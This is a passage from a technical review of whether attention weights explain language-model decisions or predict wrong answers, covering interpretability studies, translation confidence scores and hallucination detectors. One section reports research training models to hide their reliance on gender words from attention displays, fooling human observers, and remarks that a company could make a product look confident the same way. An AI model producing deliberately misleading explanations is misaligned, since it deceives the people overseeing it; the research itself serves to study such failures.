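In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used an easier test. They checked only whether attention weights predict the importance of the representations that enter the attention layer, not how those representations relate to the original words. Their models sorted questions by topic and predicted the ratings in reviews of films, products and businesses. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and compared the effect with that of removing a random weight.

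Removing the largest weight nearly always affected the model's output at least as much as removing the random one, and most exceptions were near-ties. But in the vast majority of documents, removing the largest weight did not change the model's decision. This surprised Serrano and Smith, because some of these models typically attended over ten sentences or fewer. Part of the explanation is that several sentences in a question about sport may each reveal the topic, as in the example of the four agreeing passages, but here in real data.

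Serrano and Smith also removed attention weights one at a time, from largest to smallest, until the model's decision changed. Ordering the removals by gradient instead often changed the decision in fewer steps. In every model that mixed information between words or sentences before the attention layer, the gradient order needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention order did. In models without this mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. They conclude that attention is a noisy predictor of importance, which is more moderate than the title of Jain and Wallace's paper and fits both sets of results better.

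### Weights that carry information themselves

Attention weights are supposed to select information from the text, but they can also carry information that the rest of the model uses. In an extreme example from Bai and colleagues, a model could attend to the first word of every positive review and the last word of every negative one, whatever those words were. The later layers could then classify a review solely by which end of the text had the weight.

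To see whether models learn anything like this, the researchers trained classifiers on film reviews and restricted attention to the first five words of each review and four letters, A, B, C and D, which they added to every review. The letters carried no information about the film, so a model that attended to meaningful words should have ignored them. In the simpler version of the classifier, the letters received 68.3% of the attention weight for positive reviews, nearly all of it on A, and 93.5% for negative reviews, spread over B, C and D. A more complex version showed the same split between A and the other letters, though the letters received only 17.0% of the weight for positive reviews.

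The researchers suggest that A had a slight advantage because its fixed word vector was a little closer to that of "good" than to that of "bad". The attention layer had processed the whole review and encoded the result in which letters it weighted. The flatness of attention was also part of this encoding and had nothing to do with how sure the model was. The weight sat mostly on one letter for positive reviews and was spread over three for negative ones.

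#### Training a model to show misleading weights

Pruthi and colleagues went further and trained models to hide what they relied on. One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. The researchers removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data, so that gender became a useful clue. A recurrent model reached 96.4% accuracy with gender words in the text and 93.3% without them. They then added a penalty to the training objective:

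penalty = −λ log(1 − *m*)

Here *m* is the total attention weight on gender words, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.1, the weight on gender words fell from 50.3% to 0.08%, and accuracy stayed at 96.4%. In a second task, the researchers labelled biographies by their pronouns alone, so a model without access to the pronouns could not do well. The weight on pronouns fell from 96.8% to less than a millionth of a percent, and accuracy stayed at 100%.

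Penalising attention to the forbidden words sometimes lowered accuracy. When those words were an entire film review, next to an irrelevant sentence from Wikipedia, accuracy in judging the review fell from 76.9% to 60.6%. In the successful cases, the recurrent network could pass the information to neighbouring words, which the penalty did not cover. When the researchers blocked that route, the models tended to enlarge the vectors of the forbidden words to make up for their tiny weights. The measure that Kobayashi and colleagues propose should detect the enlarged vectors, but not the information passed to neighbouring words.

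People who saw the manipulated weights believed that the models did not use gender. The results show that two equally accurate models can have completely different attention weights, so accurate predictions don't guarantee informative weights. They don't show that ordinary attention is deceptive, because ordinary training doesn't include the penalty that produced the manipulated weights. A company that wanted its product to look confident could presumably penalise flat attention in the same way.

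### Tests on current language models

Most of these experiments used small recurrent networks or other simple classifiers with one or two attention layers. The transformers tested, such as BERT, were early ones. Current language models have a thousand or more attention heads and generate free text. Serrano and Smith warn that checking whether the decision changes is too crude a test for text generation, because almost any alteration might change the output. Each layer mixes information from different tokens, so individual weights are harder to interpret in models with more layers. But having so many heads also makes it more likely that some of them track what the model uses.

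Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, tested that possibility. They define a piece of the context as influential if removing it lowers the probability that the model writes the same answer. Their method, AT2, gives each head a learned coefficient and scores each piece of the context like this:

score of *s* = Σ<sub>*h*</sub> θ<sub>*h*</sub> *A<sub>h</sub>*(*s*)

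where *A<sub>h</sub>*(*s*) is the weight that head *h* gives to the tokens in *s*, averaged over the steps of the answer, and θ<sub>*h*</sub> is that head's coefficient. The sum covers every head in every layer. To learn the coefficients, they took 2,000 examples and made 32 random removals for each, dropping every token with a probability of one half. They then fitted θ so that the scores predicted the effects of these removals. That costs about 64,000 runs of the model, but only once. Scoring a new answer afterwards takes less than half the time of a single run.

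One of their examples shows why the coefficients matter. Phi-3.5-mini, a small open-weight model, was given an account of an American football game and asked for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. One head in layer 19 put high weights on 27, 21 and 25, the three distances the model then listed. Two other heads put high weights on apparently unrelated parts of the text. Averaging all the heads gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token, while AT2 identified the relevant tokens.

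The researchers tested Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3.1-8B on news summaries and three sets of questions about documents. They also tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, tracing its answers back to its own intermediate reasoning. AT2 consistently beat plain averaging and gradients, and it roughly matched a method that needs dozens of removals for every new answer. Plain averaging did especially badly on Phi-3.5-mini. Coefficients learned from a general dataset worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. Keeping only the passages that AT2 scored highest also improved the models' answers to questions that required facts from two passages.

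So attention weights in current models contain usable information about what an answer depends on, provided someone first establishes which heads to trust. A flatness score that treats all heads alike, such as More and Pawar's average of entropies, includes many heads that have little to do with the answer. Van Dijk's approach is closer to AT2, since it keeps heads separate and lets a classifier weigh them.

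Random removals also handle redundancy better than deleting one item at a time. Suppose any one of the four Lyon passages would be enough for the answer, and each is removed with a probability of one half. For any given passage, the other three are all missing in one case out of eight, and in those cases the answer depends on whether that passage is present. Each passage therefore gets some credit, while single deletion would give it none. A display based on these scores would still look flat, because the credit is spread evenly over four passages that agree.

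A passage can also influence an answer without supporting it, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues note. For example, a faithful method should give a high score to a passage that misled the model, because it influenced the answer. Users who take highlighted passages as citations may assume that they support the answer, but no measure of influence can guarantee this.

### Why heads attend where they do

Even knowing exactly which words influenced an answer may explain very little. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions an Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The model continued with "Sally", and an earlier analysis had traced this to attention on the first "Sally". The researchers do not consider this a useful explanation, because it doesn't explain why the model attended to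 that name rather than another word.

Their method splits a head's score for a pair of tokens, before the softmax, into contributions from pairs of features. In this case, part of the score came from a feature for the names of aunts and uncles, which was active on "Sally". When the researchers removed that feature from the keys of the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating the name and suggested generic names for aunts instead.

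Attention can peak on an answer after the model has already identified it as correct. In one multiple-choice question, a model was asked what year the Second World War ended, and it answered B, for 1945. Certain heads attended to option B because earlier layers had already marked 1945 as the correct answer. Weakening that mark, or adding it to a wrong year, changed the answer. The peak on B was therefore a result of the model's choice, and the researchers could only partly reconstruct the earlier steps that explain that choice.

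Two groups of attention heads in the same model respond to whether a statement is true. "Concordance heads" attend from the colour to "banana" when the question is whether a banana is yellow, and "discordance heads" do so when the question is whether it is red. Changing the colour feature that entered these heads shifted their attention and flipped the model's answer from yes to no. The same heads behaved similarly on simple sums. These interventions are good evidence that attention can play a causal part in an answer. They also show that a peak on "banana" indicates a true statement in concordance heads and a false one in discordance heads.

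An attention head found by Luger and colleagues would be even more misleading if its weights were shown to users. They wrote 185 sentences, each listing five cities and claiming that all were in one country, although one was not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any other city. Anyone who took the highlighted city as evidence for the claim would be wrong, because that city makes the claim false.

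Studying heads one at a time is also risky. To change the model's behaviour in the Aunt Sally example, Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a token, later heads compensate. When they held the other heads' attention fixed, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many. A test that removes a single attention weight could therefore underestimate how much the model relies on the token that weight falls on. In preliminary work reported in *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues found further signs that models spread a single attention behaviour over several heads, and even over several layers. They call explaining why models attend where they do the core remaining problem. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* also starts from the lack of tools for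 explaining this, and proposes splitting the space in which queries and keys interact into interpretable parts.

### Predicting errors without explaining answers

Attention weights could help warn users about wrong answers even if they mislead people about the reasons for those answers. A warning only needs a number that tends to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. In the test by Agnimo and colleagues, the number of tokens in an answer tended to be higher for wrong answers, although length doesn't explain why an answer is wrong.

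The experiments on explanation also suggest that attention can be a useful signal without explaining an answer. In the classifier that Bai and colleagues built, a large weight on the letter A did not show which words mattered, but it strongly predicted that the model would call the review positive. The discordance heads attend more strongly to "banana" when a statement about bananas is false, which could be useful in a detector even if the highlighted word made no sense to a user. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also cite work by Chuang and colleagues in which some heads were more useful than others for detecting hallucinations.

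The objections to attention as explanation therefore leave open whether flat attention predicts errors, which only tests on answers already marked right or wrong can show. The objections are still a reason to repeat those tests for every new model, since equally accurate models can have very different attention weights.

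## The first tests, in machine translation

Researchers first tried to read confidence from attention in machine translation, years before most people had used a chatbot. In the translation models of the time, an encoder turned the source sentence into a vector for each token, and a decoder wrote the translation one token at a time. At each step, the decoder distributed attention weights over the source tokens, which is called cross-attention. Chatbots mostly rely on self-attention, which distributes attention weights over the prompt and the model's own answer so far.

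Cross-attention links output words to source words, so it resembles the word alignments that older systems computed explicitly to record which word translates which. When a model translates "der Hund schläft" as "the dog sleeps", most of the weight should be on "Hund" as it writes "dog". Weights scattered over the whole sentence suggest that the model is unsure which word it is translating, so flat attention seemed to be a warning sign. But researchers often found peaked attention in the very worst translations, which made it unclear which pattern should count as the warning.

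### From alignment to a confidence score

*Agreement-based Joint Training for Bidirectional Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) treats spread attention as a defect of training. In one example, the model spread its attention for the Chinese word for "Bush" over "president", "bush" and "condemns", giving each a fairly low weight. Training two models together, one for each direction of translation, moved most of the weight to "bush". The paper also measured the attention entropy of individual words and found that it tended to be higher for frequent words, which often depend on several source words.

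A model's attention can be flat even when it predicts well. *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (2017) finds that when a model produces a noun, the entropy of its attention is a good guide to how closely that attention follows a word alignment. Attention is flatter for verbs, yet the models predicted them relatively well. It is probably flatter because a model has to draw on several parts of the source sentence to choose the right verb.

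Rikters and Fishel (2017), in *Confidence through Attention*, turned the intuition about scattered weights into a score. Their models were recurrent networks with a single set of attention weights per step, so they did not have to choose between heads. One part of the score concerns coverage, the total weight that a source token receives over the whole translation. Ideally this is about 1. Much less suggests that the model skipped the word, and much more suggests that it translated the word repeatedly. The coverage deviation penalty is

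−(1/*J*) Σ<sub>*j*</sub> log(1 + (1 − *c<sub>j</sub>*)²)

where *J* is the number of source tokens and *c<sub>j</sub>* is the coverage of token *j*. Before averaging, a token with a coverage of 1 costs nothing, one with 0.2 costs 0.49, and one with 2.5 costs 1.18.

The other part is an "absentmindedness" penalty, which is the negative of the average attention entropy of the output tokens. (The printed formula gives the entropy itself, which is never negative, but all the example values are negative.) A matching penalty measures how widely each source token's attention spreads over the output. The confidence score is the sum of the three penalties, and its best possible value is 0.

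A good translation, "he was a good man with a broad heart", scored −2.02. A bad one, which turned a Latvian sentence about 71 traffic accidents into a statement about the European Year of Intercultural Dialogue, scored −5.85.

#### Comparison with human judgments

Rikters and Fishel note that being confident does not mean being right, so they compared the score with human ratings. Two systems translated 200 random news sentences from English into Latvian and 200 from Latvian into English. Native Latvian speakers saw both translations of a sentence and rated each on a five-step scale from "worst" to "best". Where the ratings differed, the researchers checked whether the score ranked the two translations in the same order as the speakers did. They reported the results as a rank correlation, the number of agreements minus disagreements, divided by the total.

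For output entropy alone, the correlation was 0.123 for translation into Latvian and −0.200 for translation from Latvian into English. So people preferred the translation with the more peaked attention in about 56% of pairs into Latvian, but in only 40% of pairs into English. The full score did no better, with correlations of 0.086 and −0.153.

With 200 pairs, random guesses would agree with people between 43% and 57% of the time in about 19 out of 20 tests. The result for translation into Latvian could therefore be chance. The result for translation into English is below that range, in the opposite direction from the one expected, although leaving out tied pairs makes the range somewhat wider.

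Each comparison was between two different systems, and if one generally has sharper attention, it will tend to score higher whether or not its translations are better. Rikters and Fishel saw this when they used the score to choose between the two systems' translations. They measured quality with BLEU, which counts the word sequences a translation shares with a human reference. From English into Latvian, where the systems were about equally good, the chosen translations reached 14.79 BLEU, compared with 13.80 for the better system. From German into English, where one system was much stronger, the chosen translations reached only 27.06, compared with 30.53 for the stronger system.

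The score was sometimes useful for filtering training data, a coarser task. Rikters and Fishel had their systems translate millions of sentences to use as extra training data, and kept only the half with the best scores. This raised BLEU on the test set from 13.81 to 14.83 for translation from Latvian into English, but lowered it from 13.50 to 12.76 in the other direction. The gain came in the direction where the score had not matched people's judgments. Perhaps the score could identify complete failures but not rank two passable translations.

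#### Why good free translations scored badly

People rated one translation highly although it did not score well. It was about a 28-year-old who had recently moved to San Francisco and died that week. The translation conveyed the gist but left out that he was a chef and where he was found. Some word fragments and function words had no clear counterpart in the source, so their attention was spread out, and the total score was −3.45. Rikters and Fishel concluded that the score may penalise translations too heavily for not being word-for-word.

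The problem affects ordinary grammar as well as style. Latvian has no articles, for example, so a model writing "the" has no corresponding Latvian word to attend to. Fluent English needs such words, and each one can raise the average entropy. This might have contributed to the negative correlation in translation from Latvian, but the experiment can't confirm it.

### Confidence percentages on a screen

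*Visualizing Neural Machine Translation Attention and Confidence* (Rikters, Fishel and Bojar, 2017) presented a visual tool that included the score. The tool showed the source sentence above the translation and connected their tokens with orange lines, thicker for larger weights. It also gave a confidence percentage for each sentence and token. It was mainly for researchers and developers, who could sort thousands of translations by confidence, but Rikters and colleagues suggested that a translation website could also use it to explain results to the public.

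They converted each score *X* to a percentage like this:

percentage = 100 × exp(−*C* *X*²)

For the overall score, *C* was 0.05. They chose this value because it spread the results from their test sets across the whole range from 0 to 100, so the percentages do not show how often translations are right. The sentence about traffic accidents got 18%. By the same formula, the sentence about the man with the broad heart would get 81% and the San Francisco sentence 55%. If *C* were 0.1, the three scores would be 3%, 66% and 30%, with the same translations and attention weights.

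Applying the formulas to three idealised attention patterns between a ten-token source sentence and its ten-token translation helps show which patterns score highly.

| Attention pattern | Coverage penalty | Output entropy penalty | Source entropy penalty | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each output token on its own source token | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Every output token spread evenly | 0 | −2.30 | −2.30 | 35% |
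| Every output token almost entirely on the full stop | −1.06 | about 0 | −2.30 | 57% |

Rikters and colleagues describe attention lines that run from everything to everything, or mostly to a single source token, as a sign of a failed translation. Output entropy detects evenly spread attention but gives a nearly perfect score to attention fixed on the full stop. The coverage and source entropy penalties lower the total score in that case, but it remains well above the score for evenly spread attention.

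A perfect one-to-one pattern can also come from a model that has translated nothing. One model, asked to translate "Kepler measures spin rates of stars in Pleiades cluster" into Latvian, repeated the English sentence. Each output token attended to the same token in the source, and the tool gave the result a confidence score of 95.44%. Rikters (2018), in *Debugging Neural Machine Translations*, reports that such cases consistently misled people who sorted translations by confidence to find the best ones.

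Nothing in the attention weights distinguished copying from an excellent literal translation, so the correction compares the texts themselves. It finds the longest stretch that the source and the translation share, and subtracts a penalty from the score if the similarity is high enough. The penalty is milder for short sentences, since a correct translation of "Thanks Barack Obama" keeps two of the three words. The correction lowered the copied Kepler sentence's score to 25.02%.

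### Entropy in transformers

The move from recurrent networks to deeper models made the display harder to read. In Rikters's example from a model with 15 decoder layers, the summed attention from all the layers seems to connect every source token to every output token. In *Debugging Translations of Transformer-based Neural Machine Translation Systems*, Rikters and Pinnis (2018) adapted the tool to transformers, whose attention is divided among many heads.

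In *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020) made what they describe as the first attempt to use transformer attention to estimate translation quality without training on human ratings. They computed the entropy of each cross-attention head, averaged it over the output tokens, and then took either the average or the minimum across all heads. The minimum is the entropy of the head with the most concentrated attention, which might be closest to a word alignment.

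They tested these measures on 1,000 Wikipedia sentences in each of six language pairs. Professional translators rated each translation from 0 to 100, and the researchers correlated the ratings with each measure. The table reverses the sign for entropy, so a positive number means flatter attention went with worse translations.

| Measure | Sinhala–English | Nepali–English | Estonian–English | Romanian–English | English–German | English–Chinese |
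|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum attention entropy | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Average attention entropy | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Best single head | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Token probability | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Token probability with dropout | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Agreement between translations with dropout | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.31 |

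Fomicheva and colleagues ran each model 30 times with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and either averaged the token probabilities or compared the resulting translations. This took far more computation than reading attention weights. Ordinary token probability took no extra runs and beat both the minimum and the average attention entropy in all six language pairs.

Flatter attention tended to accompany worse translations in most pairs, which gave the original intuition some support, but the relationship was too weak to be of much use. For Sinhala, average entropy accounted for about 1% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 16% for token probability. Every measure did poorly on English–German, partly because nearly all those translations were good and differed little in quality.

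Choosing one head helped considerably. The best head almost matched token probability for Romanian and did slightly better than it for German. But the researchers used the human ratings to pick that head, and picking the highest of many correlations makes any measure look better than it would on new data. Like Rikters and Fishel, they point out that words in two languages don't correspond one to one, so high entropy doesn't necessarily mean a bad translation.

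### Peaked attention in hallucinated translations

A hallucinated translation is a different kind of failure from a mediocre one. Given a German sentence about moving into a hotel room and opening the windows to enjoy the view, one model wrote "The staff were very friendly and helpful." The output is fluent and plausible for a hotel review, but unrelated to the source. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (2022) reports that earlier work had often linked such translations to a pattern in which most of the attention falls on the source's end-of-sentence marker.

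*Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) helps explain why attention would peak on the end marker. It cites earlier work showing that the final punctuation mark and the end marker have value vectors of almost zero length, much like attention sinks. In almost every layer, the more weight the marker received, the more the decoder relied on the translation it had already written. The marker thus lets the decoder skip the source. Peaked attention on the marker is a sign that this is happening, even though it would register as confidence in an entropy score.

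#### Distance from an even spread

Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, used this pattern to build a detector. They averaged the attention weights over all heads in the last decoder layer and over all steps of the translation, which gives each source token a single share. They then computed the Wasserstein distance between these shares and an even spread. This is the least costly way of turning one distribution into another by moving weight around. If moving weight between any two tokens costs the same, the distance is

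*W* = ½ Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*π<sub>i</sub>* − 1/*n*|

where *π<sub>i</sub>* is the share of source token *i* and *n* is the number of source tokens. It equals the amount of weight that has to move. With ten source tokens and all the attention on the full stop, nine tenths of the weight must move, so the distance is 0.9. A high value is a warning of a possible hallucination.

The Wasserstein distance detects attention that stays on the same few source tokens throughout a translation. Because attention is averaged over steps, the distance is 0 both for a perfect word-by-word translation, where each peak falls on a different source word, and for a translation with evenly spread attention at every step. Rikters and Fishel measured entropy separately for each output word, so their method would give these two translations opposite ratings.

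Guerreiro and colleagues tested the detector on 3,415 German–English translations from a small transformer. Human annotators had marked 118 as fully detached from the source, 90 as strongly detached and 86 as repeating words or phrases. Of the rest, 1,073 had other errors and 2,048 were correct. The table gives AUROC for each of these three kinds of hallucination and for all three together. The last column gives the share of the other translations that a detector would wrongly flag when it catches 90% of all hallucinations.

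| Detector | All | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Repetitive | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from an even spread | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 72% |
| Distance from good translations | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 48% |
| Both distances combined | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 48% |
| Token probability | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 59% |
| LaBSE | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 27% |

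Distance from an even spread of attention detects fully detached translations very well, with only 3% false alarms when those are the only target. Token probability does almost as well, with 5%. Over all kinds of hallucination, the distance does worse than token probability and flags 72% of the other translations, which would make the warning useless to a reader.

Comparing a translation's attention with that of good translations, rather than with an even spread, improved the detector. The detector in the second row uses good translations of similar length and averages the distance to the four closest matches. This method also accounts for which positions in the sentence have the weight. The combined detector uses the distance from an even spread for extreme cases and the comparison with good translations for the others. Overall, it beat token probability but not LaBSE, a separate model that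 compares the meaning of the source with that of the translation.

The combined detector still missed exact copies of the source sentence, because attention in a copy moves along the sentence just as it does in a good translation. Rikters found the same weakness in the visual tool, and Guerreiro and colleagues recommend a similar solution, comparing the texts directly.

#### How flat and peaked attention can both be warnings

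Guerreiro and colleagues also tested Romanian–English translations from the same public repository as those of Fomicheva and colleagues. They counted a translation as hallucinated if at least two of its three raters gave it the lowest score. Of 7,000 translations, 237 met this criterion, almost all of them fully detached from the source. Measuring how far the attention was from an even spread detected them with an AUROC of 0.99. For the same language pair, Fomicheva and colleagues found that translations with flatter attention tended to be of lower quality.

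The two results are compatible. Hallucinations made up only about 3% of the translations, so a correlation over all of them mostly reflects ordinary differences in quality. Fomicheva and colleagues also measured attention at each step separately, while Guerreiro and colleagues averaged it over the whole translation before measuring it. Attention can be flat when a translation is clumsy and stuck in one place when it is fabricated, so a single scale from flat to peaked would have bad translations at both ends and good ones somewhere in between.

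Token probability can also rank hallucinations as less doubtful than other translations. It usually did so on Nepali–English translations, where its AUROC for detecting hallucinations was only 0.26. The distance of attention from an even spread had an AUROC of 0.81 on the same translations. The set contained just 30 hallucinations, most of them repetitive, so these figures are rough.

#### Results layer by layer

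*Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk, 2026) used the same German–English translations and examined all six decoder layers. It measured how far attention was from an even spread at every step and averaged the results. The mean distance was 0.296 for hallucinated translations and 0.249 for correct ones, so attention was more concentrated in the hallucinated translations. The paper's background and methods sections describe low concentration as the warning sign, but its results show the opposite and agree with Guerreiro and colleagues.

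The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because Onyshchuk and colleagues used a distance that increases with how far weight must move along the sentence. For a sentence of length 1, the distance is about 0.5 if all the weight is at the end and 0.25 if it is all in the middle. Some of the difference between 0.296 and 0.249 could therefore come from attention near the ends of the sentence rather than from sharper peaks.

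Averaged over the layers, the distance detected fully detached translations with an AUROC of 0.937, but reached only 0.629 for strongly detached translations and 0.568 for repetitive ones. In the last layer, the latter two AUROCs fell to 0.461 and 0.374. Both are below the 0.5 expected by chance, so concentrated attention there was a misleading signal, slightly for strongly detached translations and clearly for repetitive ones. Onyshchuk and colleagues attribute this to the layer's role, since its attention was the most concentrated of any layer whatever the quality of the translation. Guerreiro and colleagues had used the same layer of the same model and found AUROCs of 0.72 and 0.70 for these two types. Calculating the distance differently was enough to reverse what concentrated attention appeared to mean.

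A better sign of full detachment was whether the highest weight stayed on the same source token from step to step, which gave an AUROC of 0.957. In correct translations, attention moved around the source, especially during roughly the first quarter of the output, while in hallucinated ones it stayed nearly still from the start. In principle, a system could use this difference to stop a hallucinated translation before finishing it.

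*Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) reports a similar lack of movement in translations that went wrong after small changes to the source, such as a misspelling. It measured how much each source token contributed to the output, rather than raw attention weights. The contributions were concentrated at the beginning of the source sentence, not at the end marker. The marker could still have received large attention weights, because its value vector is close to zero and so adds little to the output.

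### From translations to summaries

Summarisation models with an encoder and a decoder also have cross-attention, so Onyshchuk and colleagues tested the distance on 1,116 news summaries that people had marked as faithful or unfaithful to the article. They reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on faithful and unfaithful summaries. Guessing would give 50%. With attention from the model T5-base, the distance reached 57.2% on one set of summaries and 57.6% on the other. Even these figures are somewhat generous, because the researchers chose the threshold on the same summaries they used for the test. MiniCheck, a model trained to check claims against documents, reached 69.9% and 74.3%.

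A method fitted to the first set and applied to the second scored 44.2%, which is worse than guessing. Summaries in the first set mostly reuse sentences from the article, while those in the second rephrase it heavily.

Onyshchuk and colleagues attribute the weak results to the kind of error involved. A fully detached translation doesn't draw on its source, and this can show in the attention weights. An unfaithful summary may draw on the right sentence but misreport it. If a model summarised the earlier museum sentence as "The museum opened in 1974", its attention could move through that sentence normally, peaking on relevant words, and the error would arise in how later parts of the network used those words.

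## Flat and peaked attention in current language models

Unlike a translation model, a chatbot can answer from memory, so the fact it needs may not be in its context. This makes flat attention harder to interpret than it was in translation. In tests on recent open-weight models, attention weights usually give some indication of whether an answer is right, but wrong answers come with flatter attention in some tests and more peaked attention in others.

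### A score with a fixed direction

The best evidence that flat attention goes with wrong answers comes from *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues, 2026). Its score, HeadEntropy, needs no training on marked answers. The score is based on the idea that training settles the attention patterns behind well-learned associations, so further training would barely change them. If a pattern is still easy to change, the model may never have learned the association properly.

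Ostmeier and colleagues give the example of a parent who asks whether someone weighing 24 kg can take a 500 mg aspirin tablet for a fever. The model recommends half a tablet, which is the right dose for the weight. But someone who weighs 24 kg is probably a child, and doctors avoid giving aspirin to feverish children because of its link to Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness. They suggest that the model's attention would be sharp where it links weight to dose, but diffuse where it should link weight to the danger for children.

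How easily a head's weights change can be calculated from the weights themselves. If a token's score rises slightly, the softmax raises its weight *a<sub>i</sub>* by *a<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *a<sub>i</sub>*) times that amount. Adding this up over all tokens gives

*S* = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *a<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *a<sub>i</sub>*) = 1 − Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *a<sub>i</sub>*²

In the earlier eight-token context, *S* is 0.875 for the even weights and 0.13 for the peaked ones, so it also measures flatness.

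The inference from "easy to change" to "badly learned" is weaker. A head whose job is to average over many tokens has a high *S* even if training settled it long ago. Ostmeier and colleagues acknowledge that the size of a real update also depends on the training signal that reaches the head, which they don't measure. They tested the idea on five versions of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, saved at different stages of training. On trivia questions whose right answer had become much more probable from one version to the next, *S* fell about 0.0035 further than on typical questions. This difference is statistically clear but tiny on a scale from 0 to 1. Where the right answer had become less probable, *S* changed no differently than on typical questions.

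The main test averaged *S* over tokens and heads and treated a high average as a sign of a wrong answer, a direction chosen before seeing any data. It covered five models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, which wrote the answers themselves. The table gives AUROC averaged over the models.

| Score | Trivia | Combining facts from passages | Medical multiple choice | Fact-checking | Mathematics | Average |
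|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeadEntropy | 0.693 | 0.668 | 0.806 | 0.632 | 0.879 | 0.736 |
| Entropy of the output distribution | 0.609 | 0.657 | 0.684 | 0.578 | 0.700 | 0.646 |
| Stated confidence | 0.657 | 0.621 | 0.689 | 0.619 | 0.688 | 0.655 |

HeadEntropy beat both alternatives on every dataset, though only narrowly on fact-checking and questions that required facts from several passages. It was the best untrained score for the three Qwen3 models. The entropy of the output distribution did better on Llama-3.1-8B, and another internal measure did better on Gemma-4-12B. Lookback Lens, which uses where attention goes rather than how flat it is, did better on trivia and fact-checking.

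Text length could explain some of HeadEntropy's success. None of the nine rival methods simply counted tokens, and *S* depends on length much as entropy does. If one token's score is 5 higher than all the others, *S* rises from 0.64 with 100 tokens to almost 1 with 10,000. Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 505 tokens of reasoning before answering a medical question, compared with 283 for a trivia question. If models reason for longer on questions they get wrong, *S* may be higher for those questions even if how the heads score tokens doesn't change.

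The formula for *S* also includes attention sinks. In the earlier example of a sink with a weight of 0.80, moving the other 0.20 onto a single token lowers *S* only from 0.36 to 0.32, but lowering the sink's weight to 0.60 raises *S* to 0.64. A difference in *S* between right and wrong answers could therefore come mostly from how much weight the heads leave on their sinks. That difference could still help predict errors, but we could infer little from it about whether the model had found one good piece of evidence.

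Ostmeier and colleagues also trained a classifier on the separate values of *S* for each head. On new questions from the dataset it was trained on, it reached an average AUROC of 0.867. On other datasets, it did no better than the plain average over heads (a difference of 0.001), so most of the gain from training was specific to one kind of question.

### Extreme peaks in wrong answers

Van Dijk uses a trained classifier throughout. For each answer, the method computes every head's attention divergence at each step and averages it over the answer's tokens. For Mistral-7B, this gives 1,024 numbers. Logistic regression then turns them into an estimated probability that the answer is right:

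*P*(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b* − Σ<sub>*h*</sub> *w<sub>h</sub>* *D<sub>h</sub>*))

where *D<sub>h</sub>* is the average divergence of head *h*, and the training sets *w<sub>h</sub>* and *b* using answers already marked right or wrong. A penalty on the absolute size of the *w<sub>h</sub>* sets many of them to zero, so the classifier relies on a limited number of heads.

The models wrote their own answers, and a program compared these with reference answers. The table gives AUROC on questions held out from training.

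| Dataset | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions, multiple choice) | 0.906 | 0.906 | 0.891 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.835 | 0.846 | 0.835 |
| HotpotQA (combining facts from passages) | 0.804 | 0.796 | 0.778 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.767 | 0.945 | 0.789 |

These results are good, but some details call for caution. The TriviaQA results for Llama and Mistral are identical down to the margins of error, which suggests a copying mistake. TruthfulQA contributed only 272 questions per sample. Van Dijk took the scores for rival methods from two other papers instead of rerunning the methods. On HotpotQA with Mistral-7B, for example, attention divergence reached 0.78, compared with a previously reported 0.70 for disagreement between repeated samples. Different questions or marking rules could explain some of that gap.

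Some of the signal appears before the model writes anything. For Llama on TriviaQA, attention within the prompt alone gave an AUROC of 0.767, compared with 0.871 for attention during the answer. Van Dijk suggests this is because some prompts are ambiguous or lack context. Another possibility is that attention within a question reflects its topic or wording, and the classifier learns which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong. A warning based on prompt attention could appear before the answer, but it could not distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

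#### The direction depends on the measure

Peaked attention in head *h* counts in favour of the answer if *w<sub>h</sub>* is positive and against it if *w<sub>h</sub>* is negative. A classifier can mix both kinds of head and still reach an AUROC of 0.9, so the classifier's AUROC doesn't show whether flat attention is a bad sign.

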